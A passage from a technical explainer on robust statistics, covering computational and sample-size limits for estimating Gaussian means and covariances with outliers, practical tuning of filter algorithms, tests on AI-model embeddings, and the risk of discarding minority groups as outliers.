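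The 2023 paper on Huber contamination extends this limitation to algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data, another broad class. In later work on selectively missing data, Diakonikolas and colleagues call such bounds "strong formal evidence" of a gap between what is possible with unlimited computing time and what is possible efficiently. The bounds make an efficient algorithm unlikely without proving that none exists.

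The barrier is computational rather than statistical. *Statistically optimal robust mean and covariance estimation for anisotropic Gaussians* (Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) shows that even when the adversary replaces points, some estimator of the mean has error of order ε times the largest standard deviation, plus sampling noise.

Although the bound is super-polynomial, it is also weak at realistic values of ε. For an error of O(ε), the exponent of d is a constant times log^(1/4)(1/ε). This factor is about 1.5 at ε = 0.01 and only about 1.9 at ε = 10⁻⁶. The theorem rules out a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but for any fixed ε it allows a fixed power of d.

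Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches error O(ε) under replacement, with a running time and sample size of d^(O(√log(1/ε))), times a factor that depends only on ε. It starts with the ordinary filter and then checks all moments up to order k, where k is a constant times √log(1/ε). A moment that differs too much from its Gaussian value indicates outliers, which the algorithm deletes. Once the moments agree with their Gaussian values in almost all directions, the mean must be accurate to O(ε) in those directions, and the algorithm uses exhaustive search to estimate it in the others. But even checking fourth moments in 400 dimensions involves about 26 billion averages, and the algorithm removes only a factor of √log(1/ε) from the error, which is 2.1 at ε = 0.01.

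## How many samples are needed

Once there are enough samples, a robust estimator's error depends only on ε. Reaching this error takes on the order of d/ε² samples for the mean when the covariance is known, and d²/ε² for the covariance in relative Frobenius distance. Reaching the same error on clean data takes just as many, so outliers limit the accuracy but don't increase the number of samples needed. However, corruption seems to make efficient algorithms need many more samples for two problems that are easier on clean data, estimating the covariance in relative spectral distance and estimating a mean with few nonzero coordinates.

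### Why fewer samples are not enough

An adversary may choose to corrupt nothing, so a robust estimator needs at least as many samples as an ordinary estimator needs on clean data. *On the Sample Complexity of Privately Learning Unbounded High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2020) describes the sample counts for clean data, d/ε² and d²/ε², as folklore.

The standard argument reduces estimation to identifying one Gaussian from a finite set. For the mean, we can choose about 2^(cd) Gaussians, for some constant c, whose means are all about ε apart. An estimator with a small enough error could tell which of them produced the data. Identifying one of 2^(cd) candidates takes about d units of information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two candidates is about ε², so a single sample provides at most about ε² units. The estimator therefore needs at least about d/ε² samples.

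There are far more candidates for the covariance. *Some techniques in density estimation* (2018) describes candidates that each have slightly more variance in a different subspace. If the extra variance is about ε/√d along each of a constant fraction of the d directions, the squares add up to about ε², so the divergence is also about ε². There is room for about 2^(cd²) such subspaces, which raises the number of samples needed to d²/ε². *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures* (2017) proves this bound up to a factor of log(1/ε).

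In both cases, the number of samples needed is roughly the number of unknown parameters divided by ε². The table gives this number for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The dimension in the last row is a common length for the internal vectors of language models.

| Dimension d | Mean, known covariance (d/ε²) | Covariance, relative Frobenius distance (d²/ε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
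| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 4,096 | 410,000 | 1.7 billion |

The constants matter in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues used 10d/ε² samples in their experiments on the mean. At 4,096 dimensions and four bytes per number, 1.7 billion samples would need about 27 terabytes of storage. These counts apply to the general-purpose contamination models. Driving the error to zero under mean-shift or realizable contamination takes far more data.

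### From d³ to d²

The algorithm in the first version of *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions* needed about d³/ε² samples to learn an arbitrary Gaussian, or 100 billion for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. Diakonikolas and colleagues later reduced this to d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, with almost the same algorithm but a proof that assumes less about the inliers.

The proof that the filter doesn't delete too many inliers relies on the inlier sample having light tails along every direction at once or, for covariance estimation, along every quadratic polynomial. The first analysis set such tight limits on these tails that only a very large sample meets them everywhere.

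The later analysis, in *Being Robust*, starts from what the outliers have to do. If they add too much to the variance, then for some distance T, a share of roughly ε/T² of the points must be outliers beyond T. It is therefore enough if fewer than about ε/T² of the inliers lie beyond T. For the mean, the exact condition is that the share of inliers beyond T differs from the Gaussian probability by at most

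ε/(T² L), where L = log(d log(d/(ετ)))

and τ is the acceptable failure probability. The factor L is there because shares of ε/T² at every distance up to about √d would add up to a variance of ε times a logarithm. Dividing by L brings the total back to about ε.

This requirement is loose. With 400 coordinates and ε = τ = 0.1, it allows about one inlier in 2,100 to be more than 5 standard deviations from the mean along any direction, compared with about one sample in 1.7 million for a Gaussian.

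The proof that d/ε² samples are enough for the mean, up to logarithms, treats small and large distances T from the mean separately. For small T, the fraction of samples farther than T from the mean is close to the true probability in every direction at once, as in the proof for the Tukey median. For large T, the Gaussian probability is so small that the chance of this fraction exceeding its allowed limit in any one direction is about e^(−cnε), ignoring logarithms. This is small enough for a union bound over 2^(O(d)) closely spaced directions. The covariance proof works the same way, but with quadratic polynomials, which have about d² coefficients instead of d.

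### Errors in the worst single direction

On clean data, the relative spectral error of the sample covariance is about √(d/n), so a fixed accuracy such as 10% takes on the order of d samples. Order d samples are also enough for corrupted data if computing time is unlimited and ε is small enough to allow that accuracy. The matrix depth estimator of Chen and colleagues is one method that achieves this. But when ε is a constant, there is evidence that efficient algorithms need about d² samples.

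An example shows what makes the problem hard. Suppose the true variance is 0.5 along one unknown direction and 1 along all perpendicular ones. The adversary makes 10% of the points outliers and puts them about 2.35 from the mean along the unknown direction, half on each side. The total variance along it is then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.35² ≈ 1,

so the covariance matrix is the identity. Third moments vanish by symmetry. The first sign of trouble is the fourth moment along the hidden direction, which is 3.7 instead of 3. If we knew the direction, the scaled median absolute deviation would put the variance at 0.64, much closer to the truth than the sample variance of 1. Finding it from fourth moments is expensive because there are about d⁴ of them, and sampling noise hides the difference until n is about d².

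Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a general version in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds*. An algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs either exponentially many queries or answers about as precise as d² samples can provide. They point out that this limits running time rather than sample size, since a slow algorithm of the same kind needs only about d samples. There is no such gap between fast and slow algorithms for relative Frobenius distance, because even clean data require d² samples.

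### Fewer samples when there are few outliers

The d² barrier applies when ε stays constant as the dimension grows. With fewer outliers, an efficient algorithm can use fewer samples. The best polynomial-time methods needed about εd² samples until *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to nearly ε²d² + d. That almost matches a lower bound for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data.

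The table compares the sample counts for 4,096 dimensions and a spectral error that does not grow with the dimension, again omitting constants and logarithmic factors. No estimator can bring this error below a constant multiple of ε, so with 10% outliers, even an unlimited number of samples cannot reduce the error to 10%.

| Corrupted fraction | Earlier efficient methods (εd² + d) | *SoS Certificates* (ε²d² + d) | Unlimited computing (d) |
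|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 million | 170,000 | 4,100 |
| 1% | 170,000 | 5,800 | 4,100 |
| 0.1% | 21,000 | 4,100 | 4,100 |

Both efficient methods rely on a certificate that no small group of inliers accounts for much of the variance in any direction. If S is any group of at most εn inliers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its contribution along a direction v:

(1/n) Σ over i in S of (v·Xᵢ)² ≤ √ε · √((1/n) Σ over all i of (v·Xᵢ)⁴).

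An efficient algorithm can verify that the average fourth power in every direction is at most about 1 + d²/n. The right-hand side is then about √(ε + εd²/n), which is small only if n is much larger than εd².

The newer certificate replaces fourth powers with products of inner products around a cycle of points, such as (X₁·X₂)(X₂·X₃)(X₃·X₄)(X₄·X₁). Bounding these products directly fails because they share some of their randomness. For example, if one point is unusually far from the origin, every product that contains it tends to be large. The proof separates out the shared parts and handles them by induction on the length of the cycle. The remaining parts behave almost like independent noise, and the bound improves to about √ε + (ε²d²/n)^(1/4), apart from a small power of d.

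For any γ > 0, the algorithm needs about ε²d^(2+2γ) + d^(1+γ) samples and runs in time n^(O(1/γ)), so a smaller γ reduces the number of samples needed but increases the exponent in the running time. With γ = 0.1 and 4,096 dimensions, the first term is about five times ε²d². Even if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, the running time would be n¹⁰, or more than 10⁵² operations for n = 170,000.

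*A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) gives a much faster algorithm for a narrower range of ε. It needs about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, as long as ε is well below 1/√d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limit is 10% for 100 dimensions, 3.2% for 1,000 and 1.6% for 4,096. The running time is (n + d)^(ω + ½), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (3 for the schoolbook method). With probability at least 3/4, the relative spectral error is at most ½.

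The algorithm compares pairs of points by their inner products. In whitened coordinates, outliers that noticeably inflate the variance along some direction must lie about 1/√ε from the center along it, so that direction alone contributes about 1/ε to the inner product of two outliers on the same side. Two inliers typically have an inner product of about √d in magnitude. At ε = 0.001 and d = 4,096, these values are 1,000 and 64, so the outliers are easy to detect. At ε = 0.05, the first value is only 20, which is too small to distinguish outliers from inliers.

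In each round, the algorithm discards points whose norm is too large, then collects the points that belong to a pair with a large inner product. It splits the data in two and whitens each half with the covariance of the other. If the collected points account for much of the variance in some direction, it randomly deletes some of them, with a higher probability for those further out along that direction, and starts another round. Outliers can cause some inliers to be collected, but at most a fraction of about ε + ε²d of the data, which is small when ε is well below 1/√d. Duchi and colleagues write that the estimator "fails catastrophically" above that limit.

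It also works for heavy-tailed inliers, but the limit on ε is stricter. If only the fourth moments are bounded, ε must be below about d^(−3/4), which is about 0.2% for 4,096 dimensions.

### The mean when the covariance is unknown

The sample count of d/ε² for estimating the mean assumes that we know the covariance. If we first have to estimate the covariance in relative Frobenius distance, the whole procedure takes d²/ε² samples, even if we only want the mean.

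A rougher estimate needs far fewer samples, because sampling noise only has to fall below √ε instead of ε. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the filter with a random cutoff reaches an error of O(σ√ε) with about (d/ε)·log d samples.

This error is relative to the largest standard deviation, so the guarantee can be useless along directions where the variance is small. Measuring the error in whitened coordinates fixes this, but again requires enough samples to estimate the covariance. *SoS Certificates* gives an efficient algorithm with an error of O(√ε) in whitened coordinates, using as many samples as covariance estimation does. It also gives the first evidence that efficient algorithms need about ε²d² samples for this task. Without whitening, a slightly larger sample reduces the error below order √ε by a factor of a small power of ε.

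### Using known structure

If we know something about the mean or the covariance, we may need fewer samples because there are fewer possibilities to tell apart. On clean data, *Learning Sparse Fixed-Structure Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (2021) shows that a Gaussian with independent coordinates needs about d/ε² samples, because only d variances are unknown. If each coordinate is instead a linear function of up to p others plus noise, and we know which ones, we can need as many as pd/ε² samples.

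A mean is k-sparse if at most k of its coordinates are nonzero. On clean data we can simply keep the k largest coordinates of the sample mean, which takes about k log d/ε² samples. With outliers and unlimited computing time, *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) gives a count of

(k log(d/k) + log(1/τ))/ε²,

which is hardly different. Efficient algorithms need about k² in place of k. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* reaches an error of O(ε) with (k² log d + log(1/τ))/ε² samples, times a power of log(1/ε).

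The square comes from the search for outliers. A sparse filter only has to check directions with at most k nonzero coordinates, but finding the one with the most variance is computationally hard. The algorithm instead picks k rows of Σ̂ − I, and k entries in each, to make the sum of the squared entries as large as possible. This search is easy, but it picks up the noise in k² entries. Each entry has noise of about 1/√n, and picking the largest ones adds a factor of √log d, so the total is about k√(log d/n). Keeping this below ε takes k² log d/ε² samples.

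Efficient algorithms probably can't use many fewer samples. The statistical query bounds suggest that they need k² samples when ε is constant. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) derives a lower bound of about k²ε²/ρ⁴ samples for an error of ρ, which is k²/ε² when ρ equals ε. This bound relies on a conjecture about how hard it is to find a small, densely connected group hidden in a random network.

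For 4,096 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the sample count for efficient algorithms is about 83,000 when k = 10, compared with 410,000 without sparsity. It rises to 330,000 at k = 20, and above about k = 22 the count without sparsity is lower.

For covariances, *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, from October 2026, gives a general formula. It assumes that Σ belongs to a known set K that is star-shaped, meaning that straight lines from some centre to every other member stay inside K. It also assumes that the eigenvalues lie between two positive constants and that ε is below 1/32. The sampling part of the error is about the largest δ for which nδ² is at most log M, where M is the number of clearly different matrices that fit into K within a distance δ of each other. This is the guessing game again, with only the members of K as candidates.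 Outliers add between ε and ε log(1/ε), up to constants.

One application is estimating a covariance of the form I + xxᵀ, where x has length at most 1 and at most s nonzero coordinates. The squared sampling error is about (s/n)·log(1 + d/(2s)). For 4,096 coordinates, s = 20 and ε = 0.03, about 100,000 samples are enough, compared with 19 billion for an arbitrary covariance. The estimator runs a tournament between candidate matrices, which is computationally infeasible at this size. *Robust Sparse Estimation* gives an efficient algorithm for the same model that needs about s² log d/ε² samples, or 3.7 million here. Efficient algorithms need the s² factor even on clean data.

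If each column of Σ has at most s nonzero entries, the squared sampling error falls from about d²/n to about (sd/n)·log d. This result assumes n is at least of order d², so it doesn't show that fewer samples suffice for a rough estimate.

### The failure probability

Lowering the failure probability τ only slightly increases the number of samples needed when log(1/τ) is added to the dimension, as in the bounds for the Tukey median and for sparse means. For example, when d is 4,096, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises d + log(1/τ) from 4,098 to 4,103.

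The theorem for an arbitrary Gaussian in *Robust Estimators* instead multiplies d²/ε² by log⁵(1/τ), so the same change in τ increases the count by a factor of 243. Repetition can increase the probability of success with fewer samples. If an estimator's error is at most r with probability 9/10, we can split the data at random into 14 batches and run the estimator on each. With probability above 0.999, more than half of the estimates are within r of the truth. Any estimate that lies within 2r of more than half of the batch estimates then has an error of at most 3r. This method needs 14 times as much data and triples the error bound.

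### Deciding what can be estimated

Before choosing an algorithm, we can compare n, d and ε to see which quantities we can estimate. The steps below omit constants, so narrowly passing a check doesn't guarantee that the quantity can be estimated. The example uses n = 200,000 points, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05.

1. For the mean with a known covariance, compute √(d/n) and ε√log(1/ε). The larger one sets the error. Here they are 0.07 and 0.09, so the mean is within reach and more data would help only a little. If n is below d, sampling noise alone exceeds one standard deviation.
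2. For the whole Gaussian, compute d/√n. Here it is 2.2, and a relative Frobenius error above 1 gives no useful bound on total variation. An error of 0.05 would take 400 million points.
3. For the variance in every direction, check that n is well above both d and ε²d². Here they are 1,000 and 2,500, so the sample is large enough. Then compare ε with 1/√d, which is 0.03. Since ε is larger, the fast algorithm has no guarantee, and the sum-of-squares methods are too slow to run.
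4. For the mean with an unknown covariance, compare n with (d/ε)·log d. Here this is about 140,000, so an error of order √ε, or 0.22 times the largest standard deviation, is within reach.
5. If the sample is too small for the target, look for structure that is known in advance. A sparse mean helps an efficient algorithm only if k is below about √(d/log d), which is 12 here. With k = 5, about 69,000 points would be enough for an error of order ε, compared with 400,000 for an arbitrary mean.

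## Running the estimators on real data

The theorems behind the filter leave constants unspecified and assume a known ε and Gaussian inliers, so running it on real data means choosing several settings. In *Being Robust*, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a literal implementation of the first filter often deleted no outliers at all. After tuning, its error in simulations nearly matched the error obtained from clean data. Later tests on embeddings, the vectors that AI models use to represent words and images, gave much less favourable results.

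### Choosing the settings

A filter needs an assumed corrupted fraction ε, a stopping threshold, a centre from which to measure distances, and a cutoff for deleting points. The assumed ε affects both the threshold and the cutoff. It should be at least as large as the true fraction, since the guarantees don't cover smaller values.

The theory sets the stopping threshold for the largest eigenvalue at 1 + C·ε·log(1/ε) but doesn't specify C. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) reports that the filter's public code uses C = 3, which gives a threshold of 1.69 at ε = 0.1 and 1.14 at ε = 0.01. These thresholds are suitable only when there are many more points than dimensions.

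The original filter measures distances from the sample mean and must allow for a large error in that mean, 5.7 standard deviations in the earlier 400-dimensional example. Diakonikolas and colleagues got better results in practice by measuring from the median of the projected points. The version that Anderson and Phillips tested also uses the median, with an allowance of only 2ε, or 0.2.

The cutoff matters most for covariance estimation. The main term in the tail test is C₁e^(−C₂T), the largest share of points allowed beyond a distance T. Raising C₂ lowers this limit, so the filter deletes more points. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the best C₂ depends on the dimension, and they search for it automatically, rerunning the filter with different values until it deletes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. With 20,000 points and ε = 0.05, that is between 500 and 1,500 deletions. (Their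 description of the search adjusts C₂ in the wrong direction. Under the formula, C₂ must increase when the filter deletes too few points.) The search greatly improved their accuracy, but it tunes the filter to delete about a fraction ε of the data even if there are fewer outliers.

To estimate the mean, Anderson and Phillips multiplied the expected Gaussian tail by a constant. With a constant of 0.5 or 1, the filter classified every point as an outlier. Values from 2.5 to 50 gave mostly similar errors, and they chose 5.

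### The 2017 experiments

In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first experiments with these settings. They tested mean estimation with ε = 0.1 in 100 to 400 dimensions, using 10d/ε² points in d dimensions, or 400,000 when d = 400. The inliers had identity covariance and a mean of 1 in every coordinate. Half of the outliers had coordinates of 0 or 1 at random, both ordinary values for an inlier. The other half were zero in all but the first two coordinates, where some values were much larger. Together, the outliers shift the sample mean by about 1.5 in 400 dimensions.

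The benchmark was the sample mean of the inliers alone, which has an error of about 0.03 at that sample size. The filter's error was almost identical to the benchmark's in every dimension tested. The dimension-halving algorithm by Lai and colleagues had the second-lowest error. The errors of four simpler methods grew with the dimension: the sample mean, the geometric median, deleting individually distant points, and RANSAC, which fits many random subsets and keeps the best fit.

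The covariance tests used ε = 0.05 and at most 100 dimensions. One was the earlier example with all the outliers at the origin. In another, the inliers had very high variance in one direction, and the outliers had similarly high variance in a different direction. In both, the filter added only about 10⁻⁴ to the error of the clean sample covariance in high dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the algorithm by Lai and colleagues. The experiments show that the filter removed the damage from outliers, but the sampling noise was still large, so they don't show that the resulting covariance was accurate.

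The test used data from a well-known genetic study of 1,387 Europeans. When the original researchers plotted each person's genetic data along the two directions of greatest variance, the result looked like a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial outliers. The ordinary method then badly distorted the map, and so did deleting distant points. The filter more or less restored it, as did the algorithm by Lai and colleagues, though the latter stretched it somewhat more.

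The true covariance was unknown, so the results were judged by eye. The filter also deleted the data of some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey.

### Fewer samples than dimensions

The 2017 tests of mean estimation used 1,000 points per dimension. Anderson and Phillips studied samples with far fewer points per dimension. Their standard setting was 500 dimensions, at most 500 points and 10% outliers.

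The usual threshold fails here because of sampling noise. For n clean points in d dimensions with identity covariance, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is about (1 + √(d/n))². When n = d, this is 4, far above the threshold of 1.69, so the filter starts deleting inliers. Each deletion lowers n and raises the eigenvalue, so the filter keeps deleting until few points are left.

Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

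(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t = 10 leaves a safety margin. In 500 dimensions, the new threshold is 6.0 for 500 points and 10.8 for 200 points. They made the same change to quantum entropy scoring and to a method that finds weights by semidefinite programming. The table gives their average errors over five runs on Gaussian data with outliers.

| Method | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points | Time with 500 points |
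|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | Under 0.001 s |
| Filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 s |
| Filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 s |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 s |
| Quantum entropy scoring, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 s |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 s |
| Dimension halving | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 s |
| Semidefinite program, usual threshold | 1.62 | 5.62 | 1,077 s |
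| Semidefinite program, new threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 s |

The mean of the inliers alone would have an error of about √(500/450) = 1.05 with 500 points and √(500/180) = 1.67 with 200. With the new threshold, the best methods are about as accurate as that mean. With the old threshold, the filter and quantum entropy scoring do far worse than the plain average of all the points.

The ranking was similar for other kinds of added outliers, including tight clusters at the same distance as the inliers and a mix of subtle and extreme points. Quantum entropy scoring was the most consistent, with the filter and gradient descent close behind. Median of means with ten groups also did well when there were many points and few outliers. No method did noticeably better than the sample mean on clean data.

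The results were worse when the adversary deleted the most extreme 10% of inliers along one direction. No method then beat the sample mean, and in most settings none matched the mean of the original sample.

The higher threshold also weakens the certificate. At n = d = 500, outliers could shift the mean by roughly 0.8 while keeping the largest eigenvalue just below 6.0. That shift is smaller than the sampling noise of 1.05, but the adversary chooses its direction.

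### Embeddings from AI models

Anderson and Phillips then tested the estimators on data not designed to be Gaussian. They generated 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means an area of study. Four language models turned each use of the word into a vector with 384 to 768 coordinates. The land vectors were the inliers, the study vectors were the outliers, and the target was the average of all 400 land vectors.

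Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the mean of the inliers for all four models, with up to 45% outliers. It needed an extra rule to stop after deleting more than a 2ε fraction of the points. A simplified Lee–Valiant estimator, which deletes the points furthest from a first estimate, did about as well on three of the models. The filter failed badly on all four, and dimension halving beat the sample mean only when there were many outliers.

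The results for images were similar. The inliers were vectors for cat pictures and the outliers were vectors for dog pictures, with 1,000 points and up to 2,048 dimensions. Quantum entropy scoring again came close to the inliers' mean, while the filter failed. Even with 5,000 points in 512 dimensions, only quantum entropy scoring and median of means consistently beat the sample mean.

For GloVe, an older model that gives each word a single vector, the data were 100 points, mostly pleasant words with some unpleasant ones. Quantum entropy scoring was the best method in 200 and 300 dimensions but not in 50 or 100, and it never came close to the inliers' mean. The filter only matched the sample mean.

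These experiments suggest trying quantum entropy scoring first on embeddings, although they cover only a few pairs of categories. The outliers were whole categories with their own meaning, so the experiments also provide little evidence about an attacker who designs outliers to defeat a particular estimator.

### The wrong value of ε

An incorrect ε harms some methods much more than others. Anderson and Phillips fixed the true corrupted fraction at 20% and varied the assumed fraction from 1% to 46%. The filter's error hardly changed. Gradient descent got worse when the assumed value was too low, and so did quantum entropy scoring with the extra stopping rule. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator got worse in some tests when the assumed value was too high, because they always delete that share of points.

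If ε is set too low, a run often reaches its deletion limit while the largest eigenvalue is still above the threshold. If ε is too high, a method that deletes a fixed share of the sample keeps discarding ordinary points, and its estimate may drift as ε increases.

Running the estimator at several values of ε is a useful check. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a rule for choosing among the results. Let f(ε) be the error that the estimator guarantees when the true fraction of corrupted samples is at most ε. The rule selects the smallest ε whose estimate is within f(ε) + f(ε′) of the estimate for every larger value ε′.

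Suppose the values are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, with guaranteed errors of 0.51, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.10. The first three estimates are within 0.1 of each other, but the estimate for 0.025 is 0.5 away from all of them. It should be within 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27 of the estimate for 0.05, so the rule rejects 0.025 and selects 0.05.

If the true fraction is one of the values tried, the error of the selected estimate is at most three times the guarantee for that fraction. The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Every estimate computed with the true fraction or a larger one is close to the true mean, so these estimates are also close to each other, and the rule never selects a fraction larger than the true one. But the rule requires the constants in f, which the theory often leaves out, and guessing them too low can make the rule reject good estimates.

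Agreement between runs doesn't provide a valid error bar. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, Luo and Gao (2024) point out that ε can't be identified from the data, since the outliers may follow any distribution, including one that looks like the inliers. They use tail quantiles to construct an interval for a one-dimensional mean that is valid for any ε up to 5%. Added outliers can pull the 2nd percentile far down but can barely push it up, so each tail limits the mean on one side.

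This interval is much wider than the ordinary one. For 10,000 clean points with variance 1, the formula gives about ±0.62 at 95% confidence, compared with ±0.02 for the ordinary interval. A million points narrow it only to ±0.45. Luo and Gao prove that no interval valid for all these values of ε can shrink faster than about 1/√(log n), even when the data are clean.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that log(n/d) replaces log n in d dimensions. It also gives statistical query evidence that no efficient algorithm can reach even this rate. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) proves that when the outliers are shifted copies of the inliers, the shortest valid interval is polynomially longer than it would be with a known ε. If the variance σ² is also unknown, the length is at least of order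 σn^(−1/8), which is 0.32σ for 10,000 points, ignoring constants. In practice, it is more useful to state an error bound for a specific ε and the reason for choosing it.

### The wrong covariance scale

The filter's threshold assumes a variance of 1 in every direction. When we rescale the data to meet this assumption, underestimating the variance is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the true variance is 1. If we estimate it as 0.5, every direction of the rescaled data appears to have variance 2, which is above the threshold of 1.69, and the filter never stops deleting inliers. If we estimate it as 2, the filter stops too early, and outliers can shift the mean by about 0.53 instead of 0.30.

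Anderson and Phillips estimate the scale from the average variance over all coordinates, outliers included. They had tried the robust estimate that Lai and colleagues use, but it was often much too low on difficult outliers, which made the filter fail. The plain average tends to be too high, and deleting the most extreme points first reduces this error.

Rescaling the data by a single factor is not enough if the variances differ. In one of their experiments, the variances ranged evenly from 0.1 to 25. The average is about 12.6, so the largest variance is still 2.0 after rescaling. The new threshold falls towards 1 as the sample grows, so with enough points even clean data would exceed it. This may explain why the filter's error in that experiment did not clearly approach the inliers' error as n increased. Quantum entropy scoring used the same rescaling without this problem.

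To check the scale, we can simulate standard normal data with the same n and d and compare the eigenvalues of their sample covariance with those for the points the filter kept. If nearly all the real eigenvalues are too high or too low by the same factor, the scale is wrong. If a few stay high however many points the filter deletes, the inliers probably have unequal variances, and the data need whitening before filtering.

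### Inliers that are not Gaussian

Some departures from a Gaussian do little harm. Anderson and Phillips found that the best methods ranked nearly the same when the inliers had independent Laplace or Poisson coordinates as when they were Gaussian. With a heavy-tailed t-distribution, several robust methods even beat the mean of the inliers, because a few extreme inliers make that mean inaccurate.

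The estimators have more trouble when the inliers form separate groups. In another test, a third of the inliers were centred at −1 in every coordinate, a third at 0 and a third at 1, with the outliers clustered at 2. In 500 dimensions, the inliers alone have a variance of about 334 in the direction (1, …, 1), compared with 1.67 in each coordinate. Rescaling the data by a single number can't remove that difference. The filter, gradient descent and dimension halving all got much worse as the corrupted fraction rose, possibly because they deleted one of the three groups of inliers.

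The usual sign is that a filter deletes far more than a fraction ε of the data. Stopping the deletions at a fraction 2ε limits the damage, and quantum entropy scoring did significantly worse without this rule on two of the language models. The rule hardly helped the filter, which had chosen the wrong points to delete.

A better check is to run the estimator on a subset that someone has inspected by hand. Anderson and Phillips did this using only vectors for the land meaning of "field", leaving out one vector at a time and measuring its distance from the estimated mean of the others. The filter did significantly worse than the sample mean on all four models, so this check would have given warning of a problem with the filter before any outliers were present.

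We can then add a known share of outliers from another source to the inspected subset, run the estimator, and measure how far the estimate moves and how many of the planted points it deletes. Some planted points should look ordinary individually but all lie in the same direction, since distant points are easy to catch. We should also plant several kinds of outlier at once, since a method may catch one kind and miss another. Dong and colleagues found that quantum entropy scoring did especially well compared with scoring by the top eigenvector alone when the outliers were of several kinds and the inliers were close to spherical, or became so after whitening. Passing such a test is evidence only about the kinds of outliers planted.

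### Too few samples

With too few samples, the filter's error can jump from near the best possible to worse than the sample mean's. At ε = 0.1, clean data can meet the usual threshold only if √(d/n) is below 0.3, so n must be more than about 11 times d. In 500 dimensions, this is around 5,600 points. At ε = 0.01 the threshold is lower, and n must be more than about 112,000.

When the filter's threshold is too low for the sample size, the filter deletes most of the dataset or returns very different estimates on two random halves of it. To distinguish this failure from a problem with the data, we can simulate clean Gaussian points with the same n and d and run the filter on them with the same settings. It should delete almost none of them. If it deletes many, the threshold is too low, and the √(d/n) correction should fix it. The correction does not remove sampling noise, so if √(d/n) is already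 larger than the error we can accept, we need more data.

### A minority group treated as outliers

The filter can pass all of the checks so far and still delete people whose data are genuine. Only four of the 1,387 people in the genetic data (0.3%) came from Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues thought it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European dataset. That is reasonable for estimating the average of the majority, but anyone using the map to study the whole of Europe would lose the people for whom they have the least data.

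An analyst can't tell from the data alone whether a small group of values is an error. Jain and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the values are 0 and the other 10% share a distant value, say 21. The true mean is 2.1 if the data are clean, but it may be 0 if the distant values are errors. They use the example to prove that no estimator can adapt to both an unknown ε and an unknown variance.

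Small groups face this risk in outlier detection generally. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) argues that when the distances between records reflect group membership, smaller groups tend to be over-represented among the flagged points. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) lists small group size as one of four sources of bias in the data and notes that a group may be small because it is a minority in the population or because the researchers collected too few samples from it.

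*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) describes a related conflict in model training. Minority examples and mislabelled ones both tend to have high loss, meaning that the model predicts them badly. Some methods give these examples more weight to protect minorities, while others ignore them to protect against errors, so each method can worsen the problem the other addresses. The paper proposes clustering examples by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model, because groups and outliers are easier to separate this way.

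If group labels exist, we can compare the share of points the filter deletes from each group. A filter that deletes 5% of the whole dataset but 60% of one group needs investigation, even if its estimate of the overall mean barely changes. Without labels, we can cluster the deleted points and trace a sample from each cluster back to its source. A tight cluster could be a batch of planted records or a real population, and the source of its points is better evidence of which it is than their distance from the mean.

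If the group is genuine, we can estimate its mean separately or report the results with and without it, but both options require enough members. Four people are too few to estimate a covariance in 20 dimensions, so describing the Turkish population reliably would have required more data.

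## Using robust estimates to train and steer models

Building a machine-learning model involves many averages of vectors, and a few bad vectors can spoil any of them. A robust mean can replace the ordinary average in linear regression, gradient-based training, distributed training, and computing the steering vectors that adjust a language model's behaviour. The filter's variance test also helps find poisoned training examples. But outside the simplest regression problems, the vectors are rarely Gaussian and often have more coordinates than there are vectors, so the guarantees for Gaussian data apply only loosely or not at all.

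### Linear regression as mean estimation

Linear regression predicts a response y from a vector x of d measurements, called covariates. In the Gaussian version, x comes from N(0, I) and

y = βᵀx + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The task is to estimate the coefficient vector β when a fraction ε of the pairs (x, y) are outliers.

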